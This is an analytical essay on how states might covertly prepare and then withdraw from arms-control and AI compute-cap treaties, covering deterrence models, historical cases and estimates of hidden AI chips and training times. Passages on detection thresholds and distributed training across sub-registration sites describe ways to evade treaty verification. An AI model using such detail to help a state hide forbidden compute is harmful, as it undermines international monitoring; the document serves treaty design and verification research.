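Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study a state that can invest in arms and a rival that can start a preventive war to stop a shift in power before it happens. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A state with no secret programme could therefore be attacked because other states have concealed theirs.

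Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add progress over time. One state works on a bomb, and the other sees its efforts and progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Depending on chance, it can attack in time, attack by mistake or be surprised by a finished bomb. In their online appendix, the observer never attacks once the bomb exists and makes concessions instead, which corresponds to a warning of zero in the timing model.

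Bas and Coe also conclude that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, can encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that an observer who expects good warning can tolerate a programme for longer, which makes starting one less dangerous. A notice period could have a similar effect if it gave governments false confidence, although Bas and Coe's model does not include one.

Coe and Vaynman ask when an arms control deal can survive. In each short period, the state under the limit decides whether to cheat. Cheating costs k and produces a weapon with probability λ (lambda). If it fails, monitoring reveals it with probability τ (tau). Using only its own intelligence, the other side can support a deal if

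δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

Here δ is the weight the state gives to the next period, S is everything the two sides gain from having a deal, W is the value to the state of being armed, and V is what it gets after being caught and punished. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet. If arming is faster or more useful, the state is more tempted to cheat and closer monitoring is needed.

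A state under inspection can also expel the inspectors first and then arm openly. The other side punishes it at once, whereas secret cheating might go unnoticed for some time. But if conflict follows, inspectors are no longer on its territory collecting information that an attacker could use. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspections even when it had no weapons to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow the regime. Expelling inspectors is therefore an ambiguous warning sign. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* raises the same conflict between transparency and security in verifying AI agreements.

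Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always make a deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Perfect monitoring would reveal any cheating immediately, so the slow side would be no worse off than without the deal. This is compatible with the timing model's condition that warning must be at least R, because that condition is about whether the other parties can stop the weapon, while Coe and Vaynman's finding is about whether they would be better off with no treaty.

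Their result assumes that the treaty does not itself slow the response, which would be false for a country that had closed its factories or disbanded its design teams because it trusted the limit. It also assumes that λ stays the same however long the state has been cheating, so a failed attempt leaves the state no closer to a weapon. But in covert preparation followed by exit, secret work accumulates until little remains to be done. Bas and Coe's 2016 model is closer to this case because the programme makes progress that the observer has to estimate.

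### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later led the US arms control agency, argued that negotiators worried too much about catching violations and too little about what would follow. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) reasoned that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He made the case to a wider audience in a better-known 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?" That essay distinguished two kinds of military response, which Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Restorative measures return the balance to what it would have been without the treaty. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off, for example through a lasting increase in military spending.

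Iklé thought restorative measures would deter little, because a state that cheats undetected gains an advantage, and one that is caught ends up where it would have been without the treaty. The strength of this argument depends on how much the state valued the treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the prospect of returning to no deal can deter a state because it would lose the rewards of compliance. Iklé's argument applies more strongly to a government that joined under pressure or expected little from the other side's restraint, because it has less to lose.

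He also expected the injured government to hesitate, because a strong reaction might endanger other policies it cared about more. Britain behaved this way over German rearmament in 1933 and 1934. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, similarly argues that American governments avoid confronting violations to protect the negotiating process, and keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped.

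When a treaty has many members, some may have little reason to respond to a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them directly. Some allies had also come to trust American evidence less after disputed claims, such as the 1980s allegation that the Soviet Union and its allies had used toxins in Asia. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. But he does not think responses always fail, and cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci's view that sanctions helped bring about North Korea's concessions in the 1990s.

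R therefore includes the time governments spend deciding whether to believe the evidence and whether the violation is worth a confrontation. An open withdrawal can shorten the first decision, because the withdrawing state has itself confirmed that something has changed.

### The Soviet Union hid and stayed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons and allows a member to leave on three months' notice. The Soviet Union joined and, at about the same time, expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised suspicions of a violation the following year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and remained in the treaty.

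Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved. As Roberts notes, the United States, Britain and Russia then set up a trilateral process meant to bring Russia into full compliance.

Most of the reasons for going public did not apply to the Soviet Union. The convention has no inspectors, so the state did not need to withdraw to avoid inspection. The programme was large, but factories and laboratories with plausible civilian uses could hide it. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, so it did not need to reveal its pathogens. Withdrawal would have confirmed American suspicions and might have prompted the United States to revive its own programme. The Sverdlovsk accident shows that exposure does not force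 a state to leave, at least when it can offer a false explanation that nobody has the right to check.

### Russia and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the permitted range and made accusations of its own. By early 2019 the United States said Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

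The United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. If the American account is correct, Russia had already completed its sneakout, so the notice period gave no warning about its 9M729 missile. The United States still had work to do. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, but its army did not receive the first battery of a new mid-range system until late 2022.

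A state that cheats can therefore regain its legal freedom without announcing anything if the injured party loses patience and leaves. It also avoids some of the blame, because its accuser formally ends the treaty. Five years passed between the public accusation and the treaty's end, which fits Iklé's expectation that the injured party will hesitate. The United States may also have had other reasons to leave, notably that China was not bound by the treaty and had many missiles of the kind it banned.

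### Iran's repeated threat to leave

Iran has not withdrawn from the NPT, although its officials have threatened to for years. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021) traces repeated threats from May 2018, when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and began to restore sanctions. In January 2020 Iran said it would leave the NPT if the deal's remaining members took the dispute to the Security Council. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. It remained in the treaty even after UN sanctions returned in September.

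The United States and Israel struck Iran again on 28 February 2026. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October that withdrawal was on parliament's agenda, while the foreign ministry said Iran would follow its obligations for as long as it remained a member. Iran was also considering a Russian offer to take custody of its 60 percent uranium. Lawmakers had registered ten withdrawal proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, though the official policy of not building nuclear weapons had not changed. Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported that in late November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said lawmakers would act quickly once the leadership decided to leave. The legislation is thus in preparation, but there was no sign by late November that the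 leadership had decided to leave.

Iran can use a threat to leave the treaty as leverage in negotiations until it carries the threat out. Giving notice would end that leverage and might provoke another attack. But the strikes have also given Iran a new argument for leaving. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, reports in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) that a senior lawmaker doubts the treaty's relevance after attacks on nuclear facilities. Iranian officials had long accused the IAEA of helping foreign spies, according to Joyner's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012). If the government believes this accusation, true or not, it has the motive Coe and Vaynman describe for shutting out inspectors.

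The law would do little to delay Iran, since Article X of the NPT lets a state judge its own grounds for leaving. Iran could also do much of the preparation while still a member. Article II forbids non-nuclear members to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, but Evans reports wide, though not universal, support for a narrow reading that covers only the physical production of a weapon or, at most, its key components. During the negotiations, the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to ban "preparing to manufacture" as well. On the narrow reading, a state can lawfully reduce T a long way, provided it declares its nuclear material and accepts safeguards.

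The 2025 attacks on Iran show that rivals may respond before a state announces its withdrawal. The attacks fit Debs and Monteiro's account at least as well as Bas and Coe's, because American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel claimed that the danger was close. After the strikes and the loss of regular inspections, outsiders knew less than before about Iran's remaining time, T. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal now, other states would have to choose a response without a reliable estimate of T.

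### What so few cases can support

Only Germany and North Korea clearly went all the way from secret preparation to open renunciation, and Germany had no withdrawal clause to use. North Korea shows that a state cheating on a treaty may leave by invoking the withdrawal clause, and the Soviet Union shows that one may stay in for two decades, even after an accident has aroused suspicion. These two cases cannot show how often either outcome will happen.

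Acton lists six states that the IAEA found in violation, and one of them, North Korea, withdrew from the NPT. Treating the six as independent draws from a larger population of states caught cheating gives a standard 95 percent confidence interval of less than 1 percent to about 64 percent for the share that withdraw. That range is probably too narrow because the cases are not independent, since later governments could learn from what happened to earlier ones. The list also leaves out states that considered cheating but decided against it.

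The German and North Korean cases also provide little evidence of how much more warning would have helped, because the other powers already had time to use force and chose not to. If a government has decided not to act, R is effectively infinite, so no notice period is long enough.

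## How much computing capacity could be prepared in secret

How fast a state could build a forbidden AI system after leaving a treaty that caps computing capacity depends on what it prepared while it was still a member. Some preparations would break the treaty, and others, like Germany's officer training under Versailles, probably would not.

### What a state could have ready

The table uses MIRI's draft treaty as the reference. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from what the draft restricts, which is mainly chips, training runs and some research.

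| Preparation | Status under the draft | What it saves after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared AI chips | Forbidden in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | The wait for chips that very few factories can make |
| Chip factories | Lawful only under monitoring | Little at first if the factory is new, more if it is already producing |
| Power supply and empty buildings | Probably lawful | Construction time, often a year or more |
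| Trained engineers | Probably lawful, though the draft would monitor researchers' employment | Recruitment, and the mistakes of a first large run |
| Algorithms | Partly forbidden | Computation in every later run |
| Training data | Probably lawful | The work of collecting and filtering it |
| Saved models | Probably lawful to keep, with a limit on further training | Some of the computation already spent on them |

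Working chips, installed and connected, would probably save a state the most time after withdrawal, because it could not quickly buy replacements. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. If the other parties control that supply, a state that withdraws with empty data centers will still need a long time to fill them.

The head start from saved models is harder to estimate. Developers can stop a training run and resume it from a saved copy, so a state could lawfully train a model up to the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and continue after withdrawing. If the system it wants requires 10^26 FLOP, this would save only 1 percent of the computation. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP before the treaty began might save 10 percent, provided it is still a good starting point. Copies of such models fit on a few disks, which satellites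 and power meters would not detect.

Better algorithms let a state do more with the hardware it has. An algorithm that halves the computation a system needs has the same effect as doubling the number of hidden chips, and it can be written down in a few pages.

A state that leaves the treaty can also expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres for forbidden training, much as North Korea reprocessed fuel that the IAEA had counted and sealed. In a country with a large AI industry, declared chips would probably far outnumber undeclared ones. Undeclared chips still matter because they let the state start early, and the other parties cannot plan for them without knowing they exist.

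### How many chips are unaccounted for

The best public data on who owns AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this data to estimate how much capacity could escape a treaty. It reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming companies, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remaining 4.5 million too. That would leave about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

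These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of its cumulative total, which puts that total near 20 million in the same unit. One new chip can do the work of several older ones, so hiding a million H100-equivalents could mean hiding far fewer than a million chips.

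A million is also a weak upper bound. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, so a treaty organisation with more staff and legal powers should be able to locate a much larger share. But a government that planned to cheat could hide chips belonging to its own well-known companies, which the bound leaves out. A million could also be too high, since most chips without a known owner probably belong to small cloud firms and universities that have no reason to hide them.

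### What chip smuggling suggests

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade an existing control system. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

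Half of the method estimates how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations and reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns equipment apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000.

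The scaling depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. Epoch based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the true rate for chips could be very different.

The other half of the method is based on the market inside China, where reporters had counted dozens of vendors. For 2024, Epoch multiplied 38 to 150 vendors by about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It used separate assumptions for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who avoid middlemen. The median came to 700,000. The two halves roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both intervals are so wide that agreement was fairly likely. Earlier estimates by the think tank Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are also similar, but they are not independent checks, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed the think tank's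 method for the Chinese market.

None of these chips were hidden from a treaty. The smugglers were evading American officials. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and many of the vendors advertise, so the Chinese government could probably find a large share of the chips and declare them if it joined a compute cap. The estimate is better evidence about enforcement, because private brokers moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents past controls that the United States ran without China's cooperation. A treaty with inspectors in the chip factories should lose track of fewer chips, although the evader might be a government, which can do more than a broker.

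All these totals are also going out of date, and the later a treaty starts, the more chips there will be to find. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at the same rate in 2026, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and a 3 percent leak would be 1.5 million.

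### Keeping accounts from the factory

Supply-chain accounting compares how many chips factories made with how many inspectors can find. The Megaspeed case is a small-scale example. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks of the company's sites found servers holding about 86,000. A gap of 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show where the chips went or prove that anyone smuggled them.

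Customs records can reveal similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Investigators found the pattern after the goods had moved, which is typical of accounting methods. A treaty would need much faster reporting to stop a shipment.

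If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, the hidden stock should not grow much after the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. The method should work less well for chips made before the treaty, because their records were never meant to serve as evidence and a government that expects to sign has a reason to divert chips beforehand.

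### Finding a hidden data centre

A large data centre needs a large, steady power supply and conspicuous cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Both signs are less noticeable at smaller sites. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What outsiders could notice | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
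| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling and power equipment | High, though deliberate concealment might work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | Good, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing | Very low |

The figures for satellite images come largely from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The 10-megawatt threshold could be too pessimistic, because four sites is a small sample and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge both points and add that little is known about how well deliberate concealment would work.

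Electricity records can help identify possible AI data centres because a data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so the records can't show which sites train AI. The records also come from the suspected country's own utilities, which its government may control.

MIRI's draft agreement sets its registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, but overhead imagery becomes unreliable for detecting clusters somewhere below 10,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be illegal under the draft but practically invisible from above, and it could reach the draft's training ceiling in about a month.

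A state could try to combine many small sites into one large training run, with each site working on part of the data and exchanging results over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) treats this as a loophole in the original draft, which measured a cluster by its processing speed. MIRI now proposes that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, should also have to be registered. According to its simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of such a run and requires five times as many sites. The state would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one.

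That result is extrapolated from smaller published experiments. It also applies mainly to an evader that keeps every site below the registration limit so that each looks innocent if found. A government willing to use larger unregistered sites would need far fewer of them, but it could not pass one off as innocent if inspectors found it.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

People have to install and repair hidden chips, and some of them may talk. MIRI's draft would protect and reward those who report illegal work. Such reports can expose programmes that inspectors and satellites have missed, but their timing is unpredictable, as Pasechnik's late defection from the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A site with a few dozen trusted staff has fewer potential informants.

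A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a place the state has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six include such inspections. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the members of the executive council (the United States and China) could inspect sites at random or choose a site they suspect. MIRI argues that inspectors who reach one part of a hidden network may find evidence that leads to the rest, as the IAEA's samples at Yongbyon pointed to undeclared waste.

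Random visits are unlikely to find much in a country with millions of commercial buildings, so challenge inspections depend on a tip. The host can also refuse an inspection, as North Korea did in 1993, and leave the other parties unsure how much it has hidden. The uncertainty could be greater with chips, because the remaining evidence of a past training run is mostly data, which a state can delete.

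The eight proposals focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten classify two of them as having no measures for finding hidden sites.

### A data centre on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in unusual detail whether a state could secretly conduct a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It is a desk study, and nobody has tried anything close to this scale underwater. Microsoft kept a container of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company operates a few commercial modules near Hainan.

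The underwater cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, well within what existing submarine power cables carry, and seawater would cool it. Microsoft's underwater servers failed at about one-eighth of the rate of those on land, probably in part because there were no people around to dislodge cables.

Maintenance is the severe problem, because a large training run depends on thousands of optical connections between chips, which technicians have to reseat, clean or replace by hand. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half-hour. Nobody can repair a sealed capsule without bringing it to the surface. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues expect long delays even then.

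The heat from an undersea cluster would probably be indistinguishable from natural variation in the sea's temperature, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but wind farms, ships and pumping stations make similar sounds. Construction would be much more visible. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables needed, and most of them broadcast their positions. A state that laid its cables before the treaty, or as part of an ordinary commercial project, might avoid notice at that stage, but repeated visits by repair ships could still draw attention.

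Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a data centre on the seabed is possible but much harder than hiding one on land. This is only mildly reassuring for treaty designers, since the easier options remain. The finding on maintenance applies more widely, because any large hidden cluster needs regular visits from skilled people, and those visits create witnesses and traffic.

### The covert project in AI 2040: Plan A

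*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, estimates what a state could do with hidden computing capacity as well as how much it could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to track their chips, move them into data centres that both can audit, and slow AI development together.

A supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that the effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, of which its hidden project has around 500,000, or 0.25 percent. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed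 to the scenario, puts the share at 1.5 percent, which would be 3 million.

According to Alexander, a hidden project of that kind would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. This is mainly because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as final training runs, and the project would have very little compared with the rest of the world. The deal also restricts research into better algorithms, so the project would have fewer new ideas to copy. The forecasters think someone would very likely discover the project in the meantime, but they say that their team disagreed about the modelling and that the uncertainty is large.

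The decade estimate assumes that the project stays secret throughout. It is a poor guide to covert preparation followed by withdrawal, because a state that withdraws can add its declared chips to the hidden ones. If even a tenth of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents were in China, that would be 20 million, or forty times the hidden stock. The covert team might then contribute mainly its algorithms and a partly trained model, ready to run on the much larger hardware. The monitored stock also keeps growing in the scenario, which makes a secret project relatively weaker and a later withdrawal more dangerous.

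### Whether better algorithms make a small stock enough

Critics of plans based on counting chips argue that a small hidden stock could be enough. In the online discussion that AI Futures Project opened after publishing the scenario, one reader predicted that researchers would probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then delay superhuman AI but not prevent it. The reader wanted restrictions on publishing AI research, comparable to those on military secrets. Another participant objected that if only American and Chinese officials knew of such a method, each government could run it secretly and neither could check the other.

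The human brain offers some evidence for the critics' argument. One common but very uncertain estimate is that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, close to one H100. If that is roughly right, current AI methods use far more computation than intelligence requires, and 100,000 hidden chips would be plenty for anyone who knew a more efficient method. But the estimate doesn't show that anyone will find such a method soon, or that a small secret team would be the one to find it.

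The scenario's defenders replied that most improvements in algorithms depend on large experiments. One participant put the share at about 90 percent. If this is correct, a cap on computing power also slows the research that would undermine it. A covert team would fall further behind each year unless it could copy what others published. The defenders added that their plan does restrict some research, but they were reluctant to go as far as the critic wanted because secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

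Even gradual progress would make hidden chips more useful over the life of a treaty. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after five years 100,000 hidden chips could do what would have taken 3.2 million at the start. If it halved every three years, they could do what would have taken only about 320,000. Nobody knows which rate would apply under a treaty that restricts both large training runs and research, since all the available experience comes from years when neither was restricted.

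The effect of a hidden stock also depends on what other developers are doing. A secret stock of 100,000 chips brings little advantage if others keep advancing under supervision, as in Plan A, but could put its owner ahead if a strict cap holds everyone else still. Alexander accepts that an agreement between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model. Before that point, the parties could lower the ceiling as algorithms improve, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend. But each reduction brings smaller clusters under the rules, and these are the hardest to find using satellites and power records.

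## How the notice periods in draft compute treaties would perform

An analyst who knows how many chips a state has hidden can fairly easily estimate how long a forbidden training run would take and compare that with the notice the state must give. The notice periods in three published proposals for a compute cap range from four to twelve months.

### Twelve, six and four months

Article XV of MIRI's draft treaty sets the twelve-month period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the treaty's full text with a commentary. The article uses the NPT's grounds for leaving. The departing party notifies the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the treaty's inspections, but the party does not have to give reasons, as a state leaving the NPT does.

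Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state must use the twelve-month notice period to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems afterwards. It must either move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory, into the control of a party the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties.

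*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same withdrawal article. The two versions differ more in who governs the treaty. The earlier one has an Executive Council of 15 states that usually decides by majority, while the later one's council starts with only the United States and China.

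*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and included an exit clause. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives a party's notice, which must describe the extraordinary events behind the decision. The leaving state keeps all its hardware. Parties must report their own large concentrations of chips, but they only have to negotiate about an agency that would verify the reports. The treaty might therefore have no inspectors in its early years to make use of the six months.

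Finke recommends a notice period of four months for a compute treaty among China and the members of NATO. Some weaker AI powers would be outside the treaty, and the signatories would have no means to switch off each other's chips. The treaty would last five years, after which the parties could extend it by two years if they had not yet agreed on conditions for relaxing the cap.

### Where the four months come from

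Finke considers the danger that a non-signatory state that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the limit by the time the data centre is finished, or that state may overtake them. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a present-day frontier run, and takes construction times from Epoch AI. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but Finke uses the fastest completed construction of a frontier facility, which took about four months.

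Four months is therefore the longest a law-abiding signatory could safely wait in this scenario, not an estimate of how much warning the other parties need. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, chose twelve months to leave ample time for dismantling the leaving state's hardware. Neither notice period is based on how long a cheating member would need to finish a forbidden run.

Finke's figure assumes that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent the growth of an outsider's computing power, and that construction does not get faster. It also fits poorly with a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, which an outsider could reach without a gigawatt site, by running 1,000 chips in an ordinary building for about a month. Finke's own reasoning would then imply a notice period well under four months.

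Even with a higher cap, a four-month notice period leaves the signatories no time to detect the construction. If they learn of it two months after it begins and give notice that day, the outsider's data centre will be ready two months before they are released from the treaty.

### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the rate that If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses to define an H100-equivalent. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that rate. In a day of 86,400 seconds, one chip then performs

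990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.42 × 10^19 FLOP.

A thousand hidden chips perform 3.42 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They reach the 10^24 ceiling in

10^24 ÷ (3.42 × 10^22) ≈ 29 days.

A state that left the treaty to build advanced AI would want a much larger run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling. With 100,000 chips, a run of that size takes

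5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^24) ≈ 146 days.

The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, at least on paper:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 146 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 15 days |

The shortest times in the table are unrealistic because very large clusters lose some efficiency. The table still shows that the number of hidden chips matters far more than whether the notice period is four or twelve months. About 40,000 chips could complete the larger run within twelve months, and about 120,000 could do so within four. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at three to five billion dollars. A major power could afford that but would struggle to hide a site that large.

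The 40 percent rate could also be too low. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at 50 percent of peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. On those assumptions, the chips would work two and a half times as fast, and the time would fall from 146 days to 58.

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. A copy of Grok 4 would give a government only what was already available in 2025, and the largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger. The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore a placeholder for whatever run the state wants to complete. A real project would also need time for experiments before the run and testing after it.

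### Four ways to leave

Suppose a state has 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents and uses only these for the larger run. The table shows how much warning other parties would have, from the announcement to the end of training, if they knew nothing beforehand. Four months is taken as 122 days.

| What the state does | Warning with 4 months' notice | Warning with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the notice to expire, then starts training | 122 + 146 = 268 days | 365 + 146 = 511 days |
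| Starts training on the day of the announcement | 146 days | 146 days |
| Announces with half the training done | 73 days | 73 days |
| Announces with the training complete | 0 days | 0 days |

As the timing model predicts, the longer notice period adds 243 days of warning, but only if the state waits for the period to end. This is the least plausible of the four cases, because a state that has already broken the treaty by hiding 100,000 chips is unlikely to obey its notice rule.

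A longer notice period makes more of the training illegal. A state that starts training on the day it announces its withdrawal finishes 24 days after its treaty obligations end under a four-month clause, but 219 days before they end under a twelve-month clause. This could help other governments justify a response, although the hidden chips would already give them grounds for one.

Some of the procedures in Scher and colleagues' draft are fast enough to be useful within the 73 days that a state with half its training done would need to finish. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Political decisions may take much longer. The Security Council met to discuss North Korea's exit 89 days after the announcement. With the same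 delay, the state would have finished training more than two weeks before the meeting.

Under Finke's proposal, a cheating state might not need to give notice. It could aim to have its hidden cluster ready when the five-year term ends, refuse an extension, and start training once the limits no longer bind it. Finke recognises a milder version of this problem, in which developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse use its last years to prepare for faster work. The other parties would also know from the end date when to be ready, but they would still not know how much the state had hidden.

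### Adding the declared chips

The figures so far leave out the state's declared chips. Suppose it also has a million H100-equivalents in monitored data centres. If it expels the inspectors when it announces its withdrawal and uses all 1.1 million chips for training, it completes the larger run in about 13 days. A longer notice period would not delay the run, because the state is ignoring the notice period altogether.

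Scher and colleagues accept that letting AI chips exist may leave other countries little time to stop a state that openly breaks the agreement. If the parties decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead lets chips operate under inspection, because they have many harmless and valuable uses. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

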